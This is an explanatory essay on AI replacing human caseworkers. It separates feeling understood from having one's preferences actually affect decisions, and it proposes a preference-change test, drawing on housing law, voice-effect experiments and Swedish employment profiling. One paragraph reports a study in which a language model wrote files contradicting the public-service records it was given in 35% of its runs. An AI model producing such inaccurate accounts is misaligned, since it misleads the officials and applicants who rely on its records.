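# Feeling understood and being represented when AI replaces human caseworkers

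## What caseworkers do, and what counts as being represented

A caseworker assesses someone's situation and decides, or helps decide, what service, benefit or placement they get. Housing officers, welfare workers, employment counsellors and the staff who place foster children all do this work. Services, benefits and placements are usually scarce, and for most of the twentieth century anyone who wanted one had to talk to a caseworker. Computers began taking over parts of the job in the 1960s, and AI systems that converse in ordinary language are now taking over more. For instance, the charity Homeless Link has a grant to develop AI for homelessness case management, and three organisations are piloting it (Housing Digital, *Homeless Link tests AI to ease admin burden*, 2026).

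People often feel understood after talking with a caseworker or a machine. Whether their wishes changed what they received is a separate question, and asking it properly requires a few definitions.

### One request, four steps

Suppose a woman asks a housing officer at an English council for a flat near her father's home. Her wish has to go through four steps to affect where she lives. The officer draws it out, by asking or by letting her talk. The officer records it on a form or in a case note. A person or a rule weighs it against other considerations and other applicants. Finally, the result may or may not reflect it.

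Her wish to live near her father can be lost at any step. The officer may ask how many bedrooms she needs but not where she wants to live. The form may have a box for bedrooms but none for neighbourhood. The points table may give no points for location. Even if everyone does their job, no flat near him may come free for six years. She is present only for the first step and learns about the others, if at all, from a letter.

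English law covers several of these steps, but it protects applicants' wishes less than a newcomer might expect. Section 166A of the Housing Act 1996 requires every council to have a scheme for allocating scarce housing. The scheme must include a statement of the council's policy on offering applicants a choice of home or "the opportunity to express preferences". Chapter 4 of the government's guidance leaves that policy to each council, so a council can lawfully invite preferences or give them little room.

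### Preference, need and eligibility

The Act also uses the phrase "reasonable preference" to mean priority for certain groups, not what an applicant would like. The groups are: homeless people, people in overcrowded or insanitary homes, people who must move on medical or welfare grounds, and people who need to move to a particular locality to avoid hardship. The guidance's examples of hardship include needing to move to give or receive care, and Shelter's *Local authority duties on preference in housing allocation* also lists providing care for a relative.

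So the officer can record the woman's request for the same flat as a preference, because she would like to live near her father, or as a need, because he cannot wash or dress himself and she does it for him. The need may put her in a group that the council has to favour. One more question from the officer may be enough to turn the weaker claim into the stronger one.

Eligibility comes before need and preference, because it settles whether she can join the queue. Immigration status can keep a person out, and councils may add qualification rules, such as a period of local residence. *Allocation Schemes (England)*, a set of barristers' slides (Lane and Underwood, 2021), shows that these rules have limits. It describes cases in which judges ruled against councils for shutting out a large part of a group that the Act tells them to favour. But nobody will weigh the need or preference of a person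 who is lawfully excluded, even if the need is grave and the preference is clear.

Councils rank the applicants they accept mostly by need. Shelter's *Local authority allocation schemes* explains that some councils award points for different kinds of need, often with extra points for time on the list, while others sort applicants into bands by level of need. If a council takes preferences about location, they tend to determine which flats a person is considered for, and the council then chooses among the applicants for each flat by need. The ministry is reviewing the allocations guidance, with evidence due by 2 October 2026 and a consultation planned for early 2027. Local Government Lawyer's *Government calls for views on revising social housing allocations guidance* quotes an official who wants to preserve councils' discretion to design their own schemes.

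### Who holds the discretion

Discretion is an official's freedom to choose among actions that the rules permit. The standard account comes from the American political scientist Michael Lipsky, whose *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) gave the name "street-level bureaucrats" to public workers who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, such as teachers, police officers, social workers and judges. Lipsky argues that legislatures write the policy, but these workers' decisions, routines and shortcuts add up to the policy that people actually experience. Detailed rules do not remove this discretion. The regulations of most welfare departments were so long, and changed so often, that staff could enforce them only selectively.

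Lipsky gave three reasons why discretion survives attempts to remove it. First, many situations are too complicated for a set of instructions. Second, many call for a response to the human side of the case, since the public wants compassion for special circumstances as well as impartiality. Third, discretion raises workers' self-regard and "encourages clients to believe that workers hold the key to ...", which helps make the welfare state legitimate in the eyes of both. Clients may be right to believe this when the worker can bend a rule. Researchers have studied how much caseworkers actually use that freedom, including in Swedish and Austrian employment services. Lipsky also saw problems with casework. Caseloads were huge, staff processed people in bulk, and clients who pressed their demands risked antagonising the worker who held their file.

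*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers changed this arrangement at the office that awarded student grants in the Netherlands. In the office's early decades, officials knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. They also decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the student could pay for his own education.

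The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the step before it, and by the early 1980s the official could do little except accept or reject the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the students' forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the case only if the student lodged a formal objection. From about 1996, students entered their own data, and the office began to do without the clerks too. Bovens and Zouridis call these three arrangements street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy.

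| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human part in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Role of computers | Supportive | Leading | Decisive |
| Key staff | Case managers | Production managers | Systems designers |
| Discretion of officials who carry out the law | Ample | Little | None |

Discretion moved to the designers, lawyers and IT experts who choose how to define a vague term and which facts a form will ask for. Those choices can be legally wrong. A Dutch court, for example, rejected the interpretation of the travel expense rules built into the grants software. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) describes the same shift with AI, from large numbers of frontline staff to a small number of designers and data analysts. For the woman who wants to live near her father, somebody may have decided what would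 happen to her wish years before she made it. At the screen level, staff enter client data into fixed templates, so an officer can listen to her for an hour and have no field to type her answer into.

Automation also had benefits. Software cannot look out of the window to see who came by car, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. But they worried about rigidity, so they proposed hardship clauses that would let citizens raise circumstances the algorithm does not cover, and a guarantee that a staff member would look at an individual's situation on request.

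They also noticed that a system-level agency still employs help-desk staff, who give the public information and assistance while the software completes the transactions. Agencies had separated the friendly conversation from the decision well before chatbots could hold that conversation.

Language models complicate this because they can exercise discretion themselves, as Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Read and Ignore*. They tested ten models, most of them small or dated, on four sets of simulated public-service files, covering matters such as a city's participatory budget and a hospital's ward staffing. When given open-ended instructions such as "Do what you want," the models read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. When told to write a short summary, they produced something in 86.0% of runs but opened the domain records in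 only half. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model added later and told to see what needed doing, worked on a pending problem in 87% of its runs and wrote a file that contradicted the records in 35%. These rates may not hold for current models, which are more capable still, and none of the scenarios depended on one person's wishes. But the results show that software can read a file without acting on it, which is the gap between the second step and the third.

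When an official makes the final decision, software that communicates in natural language is more likely than other software to influence how the official uses their remaining discretion, according to *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*.

### Perceived care and its neighbours

Perceived care is a person's impression of having been listened to, understood and looked after. Psychologists study a closely related experience called "feeling heard". In *Feeling heard*, Roos, Postmes and Koudenburg (2023) divide it into five parts: having voice, receiving attention, empathy and respect, and sensing common ground with the other person. They built an eight-item questionnaire to measure it, using surveys of 194 people in the Netherlands and 1,000 in the United States. All five parts concern the conversation, so someone could get the top score before learning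 the decision. Voice is the chance to state one's views to whoever decides. Roos and colleagues point out that people can experience it without influencing the decision, and even without thinking that they did.

Satisfaction with the result is something else. The woman may be delighted with a flat near her father that the council offered her only because it was the one vacancy. The belief that her preference counted is different from both. An officer might show her that the council gave location real weight and that another applicant still came out ahead. She would then correctly believe that her wish had counted, but still be disappointed. A survey question about "how we did today" mixes all three.

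Perceived care and getting one's way are hard to separate even with better questions. *Disagreement Gets Mistaken for Bad Listening* (Ren and Schaumberg, 2024) reports 11 studies with 3,396 adults that controlled how well a listener listened and varied, only after the conversation, whether the listener agreed with the speaker. Speakers consistently rated listeners who disagreed as worse listeners. If the same holds at the housing office, a refusal will lower the officer's ratings for listening and an offer will raise them, so perceived care will correlate with getting one's way even where nobody considered the applicants' preferences. An agency that wants to measure perceived care separately from the outcome should ask before it announces the decision.

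People also overestimate how well others are listening to them. *Conveying and Detecting Listening During Live Conversation* (Collins, Minson and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 1,225 participants, in which listeners' minds wandered 24% of the time and speakers often believed their partner was listening when the partner was not. Speakers made this mistake even though listening is the first step and the only one they can observe.

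### Faithful representation under scarcity

A service gives faithful preference representation when it records a person's preferences correctly, brings them to the decision and gives them the weight that its rules promise. This does not require that the person get what they want, which no service can guarantee when places are scarce. If forty people want to live on the father's street and three flats come free, thirty-seven of them will have to live somewhere else, even if the council represents all forty faithfully.

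The courts have said much the same about statutory priority, which gives a person a stronger claim than a wish does. In a 2007 case against Barnet council that Lane and Underwood quote, Lord Justice Dyson said, "Preference should not be confused with prospects of success," and someone can have reasonable preference under a lawful scheme and never be housed.

An applicant can demand to see some of the middle steps. Under section 166A, she may ask the council which facts about her case it has taken into account or is likely to take into account, and she may request a review of its decision about those facts. That would help her discover that the officer never wrote down her father's illness, but it would not tell her how much difference a recorded preference makes.

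### The preference-change test

The direct way to find out is to change only the stated preference, hold every other fact fixed, and see whether the decision changes. Let D be the decision procedure, whether that is an officer, a program or some mixture of the two. Let p be the preference the person stated and p′ a different one. Let x be everything else about the person, including needs, eligibility and time on the list, and let s be the surrounding situation, meaning the vacancies and the other applicants. The preference made a difference in that case if

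D(p′, x, s) ≠ D(p, x, s)

If a tester tries this on n cases and the decision changes in k of them, the influence of preferences in that service is

I = k / n

which runs from 0, where no change of preference altered a decision, to 1, where every change did.

In an invented example, services A and B each place 100 clients, who rate A's warmth at 6 out of 7 and B's at 4. A tester reverses every client's stated preference, leaves the rest of each file unchanged and reruns the placements. This changes 10 placements at A and 70 at B, so clients' influence is 0.1 at A and 0.7 at B. An inspector who relied on client ratings to find the service where people had more say would wrongly pick A. A client who switched from B to A because of the ratings would get a kinder interview but lose six-sevenths of her influence.

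Tracking is the degree to which perceived care is higher where preferences have more influence. Between these two services it is negative, because perceived care is higher where preferences have less influence. The numbers are made up, so they show only that this is possible. Within each service, the clients who felt best understood might still be the ones whose wishes counted most.

A high influence score isn't always good. Suppose A's published rules let preferences count only to break ties between equally needy clients, and about one case in ten is a tie. Then A represents its clients faithfully with a score of 0.1. If B has the same rules, its higher score means that it is letting preferences override needs it promised to put first.

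### Limits of the test

Some of the difficulties are technical. A tired officer or a language model that samples randomly may decide the same file differently on two occasions, so the tester has to resubmit unchanged files as well. If 10 of A's 100 placements also change on resubmission, A's apparent influence is noise. The tester must also check the direction of each change, since a service that moved people away from whatever they asked for would score very high. Scarcity can hide influence in a single case, because an applicant who is fortieth in line for every street gets no offer whichever street she names. A tester can avoid this problem by looking at her position in each queue instead of the final placement.

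Keeping "every other fact fixed" is hard because preferences and needs often occur together. Someone deleting the wish to live near the father can easily delete the duty to care for him as well, and the test then measures the weight given to a need.

Software is easier to test than people. A researcher can run the same file through a program twice, but has to invent matched files for human caseworkers because they might remember the first one. Outsiders still need access to the software to test it. Bovens and Zouridis wanted agencies to put their forms and decision trees on the internet for citizens to use, which would let anyone change an answer and see the result.

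The test starts from the stated preference, so it cannot detect anything that went wrong before the person stated it. Lipsky observed that clients limit their demands to what they think the agency can afford. The woman may never mention her father because she assumes that asking for a particular street will make her look difficult. Preferences can also be unstable. If she asks for her father's street on Monday and for somewhere near her work on Friday, or if her answer depends on how the officer words the question, the test can show that the service followed an answer, but not that it was the right one to follow. Repeating the question on another day would at least reveal the problem.

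Finally, some requests ought to have no influence. An applicant might ask for a building without neighbours of a certain race, or for a home shared with someone who has been violent to her children, and the service should refuse. Staff can also serve individual wishes in ways that defeat a lawful aim. In December 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to integrate its housing projects racially, adopted the "1-2-3 rule", under which applicants would get offers only in the three projects with the most vacancies, and anyone who refused them went to the bottom of the list. As Lipsky recounts, many employees objected to sending people to projects where they did not want to live, and worried most about their traditional favourites, the elderly poor whites who filled the better projects. They coached those applicants on how to qualify as emergencies, while other people's files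 went missing, and some project managers did not report vacancies. The integration plan failed. A preference-change test would have shown that the favoured applicants' wishes had plenty of influence, but these were the wishes that the 1-2-3 rule was meant to exclude from the decision.

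## Experiments on having a say with no power over the result

To study how it feels to have a say, experimenters fix the result in advance, let some people speak and keep others silent, then ask everyone how fair the procedure was. Nobody's words can change the result, so real influence can't explain any difference in the answers. In most such experiments since the 1970s, people who had a chance to speak rated the procedure as fairer than people who did not. Psychologists call this the voice effect. An agency that wants to know whether clients' wishes affect its decisions needs a harder test, in which it varies the wishes and checks whether the decisions change.

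### A goal that nobody could change

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), the psychologists Lind, Kanfer and Earley reported one of the clearest experiments on having a say without power over the result. An experimenter set each of 180 male students a goal for how many class schedules to draw up. Everyone ended up with a goal of 10, but the students differed in whether and when they could comment on it.

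| When the student spoke | What happened | Perceived control (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | The experimenter proposed 12, heard the student's views, then cut the goal to 10 | 3.26 |
| After the decision | The experimenter said the goal was fixed, then heard the student's views | 2.52 |
| Never | The experimenter set the goal without asking | 1.68 |

Lind and his colleagues crossed these conditions with three others, in which students received information relevant to the task, irrelevant information or none. This made nine groups of about 20 students.

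The students had no influence in any of the groups by the preference-change test, because one who argued for 6 schedules and one who argued for 15 would both have been given a goal of 10. The reduction was scripted, but the students who spoke before the decision saw the goal fall after they gave their views and reasonably concluded that their views had contributed to it.

The ratings from students who spoke after the decision are harder to explain, because these students knew the goal was fixed. They still rated their control 0.84 points higher than the silent students did, which is more than half of the 1.58-point gap between the silent students and those who saw the goal lowered.

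Ratings of fairness followed the same order. Students who spoke before the decision thought the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those who did not speak. Relevant information also raised the ratings.

The researchers then asked how much of the effect on fairness ran through the feeling of control. A mediation analysis answers this by estimating the effect of voice twice. Let F be a student's fairness rating, V whether he had voice, and C his rating of his own control:

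F = a + cV

F = a′ + c′V + bC

The effect of voice on perceived fairness with perceived control held constant (c′) should be zero if voice makes a procedure seem fair only by making people feel in control, and should equal the total effect (c) if that feeling plays no part. The measured c′ was between zero and c, so perceived control accounted for some of the effect but not all of it.

The size of that remainder is uncertain. A five-point rating measures a feeling like C only roughly, so some of C's effect remains in c′. Students who enjoyed the session may also have rated everything highly, including their own control. The students had little at stake, since nobody's home or income depended on the number of schedules.

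### Influence or standing

Researchers have two main explanations for the voice effect. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who started this line of work in the 1970s with studies of legal procedure, thought that people value voice because it helps them get a better result. A defendant who can choose and present the evidence has a better chance of winning. The group-value account, which Lind developed with the psychologist Tom Tyler in the 1980s, holds that people care about their standing in a group. An authority that hears someone out shows that it regards them as a full member, and people value that sign even if the decision stays the same.

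The 1990 experiment supports both explanations. Inviting people to comment on a goal that was already fixed raised their ratings, which suggests they didn't want voice only as a means to a better result. Their ratings rose more when they spoke before the decision than after it, so they don't seem to have cared only about standing.

Either account could be extended to explain the result that doesn't seem to fit it. The group-value account could explain why speaking early helped more if asking for views too late shows less respect. Speaking late may have helped at all because the students who commented on a fixed goal hoped the experimenter would relent, which would fit Thibaut and Walker's account. But the group-value account is harder to reject entirely, because in the mediation analysis voice still raised fairness ratings among students who felt equally in control.

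*Action or opportunity* reports a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates in which having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, but actually speaking did not. So a housing officer who ends an interview by asking "Is there anything else you'd like us to know?" could make the process seem fairer to a woman who shakes her head, even though her wish to live near her father is still missing from the file.

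The decision-maker's manner matters too. In *Beyond 'Voice'*, Bies surveyed 102 employed people and found that they judged procedures fairer when they could give their views, when the decision-maker justified the decision, and when the justification seemed sincere. A survey like this cannot show whether seeming sincere led people to judge the procedure fair or the reverse, and people who already trust their boss may find the boss's reasons sincere. A caseworker can hear people's views and give reasons that seem sincere without changing a decision, and AI-written replies can also make people feel heard.

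### When voice turns sour

*An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) reviewed 45 independent samples and found that the fairness of a procedure affected people's reactions more when the result was poor. An agency that must refuse most applicants therefore has more to gain from seeming fair than one that can approve nearly everyone.

The harm may be to applicants' self-esteem. In later studies, Brockner, Heuer and colleagues found that a fair procedure strengthened the effect of the result on people's self-esteem, because they used the procedure's fairness to judge how far they were responsible for the result. Someone who loses after a hearing that was fair, or only seemed fair, is therefore more likely to blame herself than someone who loses in a rigged process and can blame the process.

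People who have a say and still get a bad result can also react worse than people who had no say. The psychologist Robert Folger described this in the late 1970s and named it the frustration effect. One trigger was learning that others also thought the result unfair. Asking people to speak implies that what they say might matter, and if they come to believe it never could, they have a second grievance besides the result.

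*When Does Voice Have to be More Than Only Listening?* reports two laboratory experiments in which leaders asked for people's views either before or after making a decision. People asked afterwards felt more negative emotion and a stronger wish to withdraw, but only when the leader seemed confident. The researchers had predicted that people would want their views to improve the result mainly when the leader was confident, perhaps because such a leader looks able to act on them. The experiments compared early voice with late voice, so they do not show that late voice was worse than silence.

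Repeated refusals should make frustration more likely, because each refusal is evidence about whether anyone is using what the person said. Suppose an applicant begins by thinking it equally likely that her council considers people's views and that it ignores them. Suppose also that a request succeeds 40% of the time at a council that considers views and 10% of the time at one that ignores them. After n refusals, the odds that her council considers them are

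(0.6 / 0.9)ⁿ

so she should put the probability at 40% after one refusal and at about 12% after five. A student in a single laboratory session never gets to a fifth refusal. One-off experiments probably overstate how long the voice effect would last in a service that people use for years and where their views never count.

Applicants learn this more slowly when places are scarce. If flats in the example were very scarce, a request might succeed 12% of the time at the council that considers views and 10% of the time at the other. After five refusals, the applicant should still think it 47% likely that her council considers views. She has learned almost nothing, because a council that took her wishes seriously would probably also have refused her five times. Empty consultation can therefore last longest where places are scarcest, and an honest council there will also have trouble proving that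 it listens.

### Officials who resemble the public

Scholars of public administration have studied the related question of whether people trust an agency more when its staff resemble them. They distinguish several meanings of representation, none of which is the same as faithful preference representation. *Bureaucracy, Democracy and Race* (Headley, Wright and Meier, 2021) takes its definitions of passive and active representation from the political scientist Frederick Mosher (1968). Passive representation is the degree to which officials mirror the population in characteristics such as race, religion or social class. Active representation means that officials press for the interests and desires of the people they are supposed to represent. Symbolic representation is the effect of passive representation on the public. When people see officials like themselves, they think the agency more legitimate,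 or cooperate with it more, even if the officials do nothing differently.

Active representation can change a decision directly. Symbolic representation resembles the voice effect in that perceptions can improve while decisions stay as they were.

Riccucci, Van Ryzin and Lavena (2014), in *Representative Bureaucracy in Policing*, tested symbolic representation with an invented police unit for domestic violence. According to the UNC School of Government's *Representative Bureaucracy and Legitimacy in Policing* (2016), 962 people took part online, and the researchers randomly varied whether the unit had mostly male officers or a mix of men and women, and whether its arrest rate was high or low. Participants rated the mixed unit as more trustworthy, fairer and more effective. The arrest rate also affected their ratings, but the mix of officers made a difference at both arrest rates, so a unit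 that made few arrests could look better by employing more women.

Riccucci and Van Ryzin wondered in a blog post whether the effect would appear in services with no link to gender, such as recycling. A later experiment on recycling did find an effect. But when Van Ryzin, Riccucci and Li (2017), in *Representative bureaucracy and its symbolic effect on citizens*, tested the idea on emergency preparedness with a similar sample and method, they found no effect. According to *Gender representation and the coproduction of emergency preparedness*, a conference abstract on this research, participants read about officials with male names, female names or a mixture, then said whether they would volunteer, donate money or give blood. Women were no more willing to help when the officials had female names, and the names seemed to make no difference to men either.

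Van Ryzin and colleagues suggested that the effect may depend on the policy area. Women may see a reason to want female officers handling domestic violence but no similar reason to want female officials preparing for a flood. The outcomes also differed, since giving blood takes much more time and effort than rating a unit as trustworthy.

*Does symbolic representation matter?* (Wang, 2025) combines 286 effect sizes from this literature. The average association between passive representation and its expected symbolic benefits was positive but weak. It was stronger for frontline staff than for managers, and stronger in experiments than in observational research. The last difference is a concern for anyone relying on the 2014 result, because people in an online experiment judge an agency they have never dealt with and know little about it beyond what the researcher tells them about its staff,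 while people who live with a real agency know how it has treated them.

Headley and her co-authors built a theory around that difference. A person's identity and past experiences create expectations about how an official will behave, and seeing an official who resembles them may raise those expectations. After the encounter, the person judges how it went, and that judgement becomes part of the experience they bring to the next one. On this theory, symbolic benefits last only if the person is treated at least neutrally, and repeated bad treatment by officials who resemble the person can cancel them. Folger's frustration effect has much the same structure.

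Seventy interviews about the police, 39 in Washington, DC, and 31 in Hartford, Connecticut, illustrate the theory. About 60% of officers in Washington and 33% in Hartford were Black or Hispanic. In the interviews, 35 people expressed positive views of the police and 33 expressed negative ones. If resemblance were enough, opinion should have been warmer, especially in Washington. In 48 interviews, people brought up their own encounters with the police or those of family and friends. One Black man in Washington recalled officers searching him when he was 10 because someone had broken into a nearby house.

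In Hartford, where the interviewer asked about race directly, 16 people thought officers of colour improved trust or comfort, and 13 doubted that representation would change how officers behaved. An older Black man said that officers who "put on the blue" become "blue people".

These interviews cannot show that treatment causes the difference, because the researchers chose people who were active in their communities or had attended a public forum about crime, and did not ask exactly the same questions in the two cities. Headley and colleagues call the work exploratory. But they also cite research on traffic stops in San Diego, where racial disparities rose along with the number of Black officers. A department like that would give residents little reason to keep trusting officers because they look like them.

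Symbolic representation can still change results by changing what the public does. Headley and colleagues cite evidence that women are more willing to report sexual assaults in cities with more female officers. The police cannot investigate an assault that nobody reports, so women's beliefs about how officers will respond can affect the result before any officer acts. Similarly, an applicant who expects a sympathetic hearing may mention a sick father she would otherwise have left out. Experiments with a fixed outcome cannot detect this benefit, because nothing people say in them can change the result.

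### Dividing snacks with an algorithm

Lind's students felt some control and had none. An experiment with an algorithm produced a case of the reverse. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, had 71 people in 23 groups divide snacks and drinks, which they could keep, using a website called Spliddit. Each person spreads points over the items to show how much they want them. The algorithm then looks for the division that gives the largest product of everyone's satisfaction:

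maximise u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ

where uᵢ is the total number of points that person i gave to the items they receive.

Suppose Ann gives 70 points to a chocolate bar and 30 to crisps, while Ben gives them 60 and 40. The algorithm gives Ann the chocolate, because 70 × 40 is larger than 30 × 60. If Ben changes his points to 90 and 10, he gets it instead, because 30 × 90 is larger than 70 × 10. Stated preferences strongly influence the result, since the algorithm uses almost no other information. Yet one man in the study complained that "I never got to tell them what I want". He had entered his preferences into the software as numbers, but he wanted to tell the people in his group.

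The participants rated fairness on a seven-point scale at three stages: after seeing the division, after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and what everyone had asked for, and after a chance to change the result. At the first stage, they rated their own share 5.38 on average and the group's division 4.79.

The explanation raised some ratings and lowered others. Some people had assumed that a partner was stuck with food nobody wanted, and were relieved to see that he had asked for it. Others had been content until they saw that someone else had done much worse. The explanation also moved blame away from the software. Twelve people concluded that a bad result was the fault of whoever had entered the points, and one said that "if you feel it's unfair, that's your fault." Brockner, Heuer and colleagues found the same pattern with fair procedures generally. The blame is sometimes deserved,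 because careless points do produce bad divisions, but people can also lose out because others used the points more cleverly. In one group, a man noticed that members who spread their points widely had received two items each, while another member got only one.

The next stage gave participants what Lee and colleagues call outcome control, the power to appeal or modify a decision once it has been made. Each person could try out other divisions on screen, and the group then discussed whether to adopt one. Afterwards, all 23 groups considered the allocation fair, although only five (22%) had changed anything.

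The other 18 groups could have changed the division but chose to keep it, unlike Lind's students, who felt better after a say that could not change the result. Seventeen participants said they had moved items around and found no better arrangement. These people's power depended on whether they could have changed the result if they had wanted to, so counting only the results that changed would understate it.

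The study cannot isolate the effect of this power, though. Every group went through the stages in the same order, with no comparison group, and the last stage included a conversation. Twenty-six people mentioned the human acknowledgement that came with the discussion, and 45 said they understood others' preferences better. One man learned that a woman in the group wanted an item for her flight, which he could not have known from a score. Another woman appreciated an offer of two items to make up for her low total, even though she didn't want them. Some of the gain in perceived fairness probably came from an ordinary voice effect between people.

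People also held back in discussion because of the algorithm's numbers. In one group, a member wanted to give his only item to someone who valued it more, and the recipient agreed. A third person pointed out that this would sharply lower the giver's score, the recipient became uncomfortable, and the division stayed as it was. Seven people found it hard to say they were unhappy because, going by their points, they shouldn't have been. One of them had received her second choice and felt unable to object to something she had ranked so highly.

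*Disentangling fairness perceptions in algorithmic decision making* (2023) separates some of the features that Lee and colleagues combined. Explanations improved people's sense that they had enough information, and being able to contest the decision improved their view of the procedure. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight helped. People may care more about being able to challenge a decision made by software than about having an official oversee it.

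### Controls that do nothing

Some software has settings that give users no real control. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) showed people a Twitter feed with settings that appeared to adjust it, including a slider for the popularity of the posts. In one version, the slider only shuffled the feed. People were more satisfied when they had a control, whether or not it worked, and the slider that didn't work raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. When the feed didn't match their settings, users found ways to explain the mismatch and often blamed themselves.

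This became a well-known example of a placebo control, but a later study with some of the same researchers found a much smaller effect. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 762 people drawn from a probability sample of American adults. Each browsed a feed for 60 seconds with a working slider, a placebo slider, no setting, or a button that only swapped the first two threads. Providing a setting raised satisfaction by about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, with a 96% probability that the true gain was below 0.45.

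The design also let the researchers compare explanations. The swap button did little for satisfaction, so enjoyment of clicking does not explain the results well. Neither does the variety of a randomly shuffled feed, which did not please people more without a slider, or the value of having a control in reserve, since people who left the slider alone were no more satisfied. The evidence best fitted an explanation based on expectations, in which people who used the slider, working or not, felt slightly more in control and therefore slightly more satisfied. Using the placebo raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. Only 28% of the people who had the placebo used it, which helps to explain why the average effect was small. Because people chose whether to use it, comparing users with non-users gives weaker evidence than comparing the randomly assigned groups.

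Hsu and colleagues repeated parts of the original design with people who used their own Twitter accounts, and again found little effect. They suspect the 2018 slider was useful by accident. That study showed ten posts at a time, so moving even a broken slider brought up new ones, whereas people in the 2025 study could keep scrolling. If so, some of the original "placebo" effect was satisfaction with seeing new posts, a real benefit that the slider's label did not describe.

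Research on choice more broadly also suggests that people are harder to fool than the 2018 result implied. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, in which choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome unless it actually made one more likely. People may still like having a choice, since a person can enjoy picking her own lottery ticket while knowing that the odds are the same.

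Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026), in *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content*, found that offering people control can make them both more satisfied and more critical. In the first experiment, everyone rated the same posts from a fictional platform, but half had the option to filter out toxic political content. Those with the option were more satisfied with the platform, but those who chose the filter rated the posts as more hostile than similar people who never had the choice. In a follow-up, people who saw only positive posts gave higher hostility ratings than people who saw a mixture, so better content might not have solved the problem. The researchers suggest that having the choice raised expectations and led people to examine the posts more critically. They also suggest that some participants marked posts as hostile to train the filter,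 so some ratings that looked like complaints may have been attempts to state a preference.

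## Caseworker discretion in Swedish and Austrian employment services

When software takes over part of a caseworker's job, the fair comparison is with what caseworkers actually did, which may be far from ideal. In many employment services, an algorithm recommends some form of help for each unemployed person and a caseworker then accepts or overrides the recommendation, so researchers can compare the two. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) makes this comparison for 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers at Sweden's public employment service in 2022.

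### How the Swedish service sorts jobseekers

A newly unemployed person in Sweden registers online and books a remote meeting with a caseworker. An algorithm estimates her chance of finding work without help within six months. The 2022 version calculated a score from 26 inputs, including her age, gender, country of birth, education, history of unemployment, and facts about her postcode such as its median income. It recommended that people with high scores look for work by themselves, and that others get either job search assistance, meaning coaching from a private company, or intensive support, such as vocational training or a language course.

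Caseworkers see the recommendation but not the score. They ask 11 standard questions, make their own assessment and decide. In 2022 they needed a committee's approval to move someone into job search assistance against the recommendation, and the service strongly advised them not to move anyone out of it. Otherwise they could decide freely.

Caseworkers overrode 13.5% of recommendations on the basic choice between searching alone and entering a programme, but they treated the three recommendations very differently.

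| Recommendation | Cases | Searched alone | Entered a programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent search | 118,818 | 91% | 9% |
| Job search assistance | 7,068 | 40% | 60% |
| Intensive support | 5,477 | 74% | 26% |

The 74% probably overstates the override rate. The service had no field for the final decision, so Rambjer largely inferred it from whether the person started a programme within three months. Someone who found a job first, or waited four months for a course, would look like an override.

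Even so, the software's recommendation seems to have made no difference in borderline cases. The share of people entering programmes did not jump at the score where the recommendation changed, as it would have if these caseworkers had simply approved what the software proposed.

### Need and benefit

The Swedish government wants its employment service to prioritise people at high risk of long-term unemployment and also to raise employment overall. Rambjer calls an allocation needs-based if programmes go to the people least likely to find work on their own, and efficient if they go to the people whose chances improve most. These can be different people.

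| | Chance of work alone | Chance with the programme | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karin | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| Emil | 45% | 65% | 20 points |

Suppose there is one place, and the algorithm perfectly predicts everyone's chance of finding work without it. The algorithm recommends the place for Karin, who is at higher risk. If she gets it, the expected number of the two who find work is 0.70 (0.25 for Karin + 0.45 for Emil). If Emil gets it instead, the expected number is 0.85 (0.20 + 0.65). An agency that wants as many people as possible in work would therefore do better to choose Emil, even though the algorithm predicted risk perfectly.

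Rambjer combines the two aims in one formula. Let y₀ be a person's chance of finding work alone, γ the gain from the programme, and α the weight the government puts on need, between 0 and 1. The value of giving that person a place is

α(1 − y₀) + (1 − α)γ

Karin's value is 0.80α + 0.05(1 − α) and Emil's is 0.55α + 0.20(1 − α), so Karin should get the place if α is above 0.375 and Emil if it is below. Better data about either of them won't settle what α should be. Rambjer proves that ranking people by risk is guaranteed to serve both aims only if the gain always shrinks as the chance of finding work without help rises. This condition is unlikely to hold for every jobseeker.

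*Predictive Algorithms in the Delivery of Public Employment Services* (Körtner and Bonoli, 2021) similarly distinguishes profiling, which classifies people by risk, from targeting, which selects the programmes that would benefit them. Targeting is harder because an agency has to estimate what would have happened to the same person without the programme, which requires experiments or very detailed data.

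The formula has no term for whether Karin or Emil wants the course. Rambjer's separate model of the caseworker allows for preferences in two ways. The caseworker may use a preference only to help predict whether someone will find work, or may give weight to the preference itself by counting a person's dislike of a programme as a drawback of sending her there.

The Swedish software uses preferences only for prediction. Its inputs include the occupation a person wants and whether she is looking for full-time or part-time work. If Karin names a different occupation, her score may change, and so may the help she gets. A preference-change test would detect that influence, but the influence might have nothing to do with giving her what she asked for. For example, she could be placed on a course she doesn't want after naming a job she would love.

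### Comparing caseworkers with the algorithm

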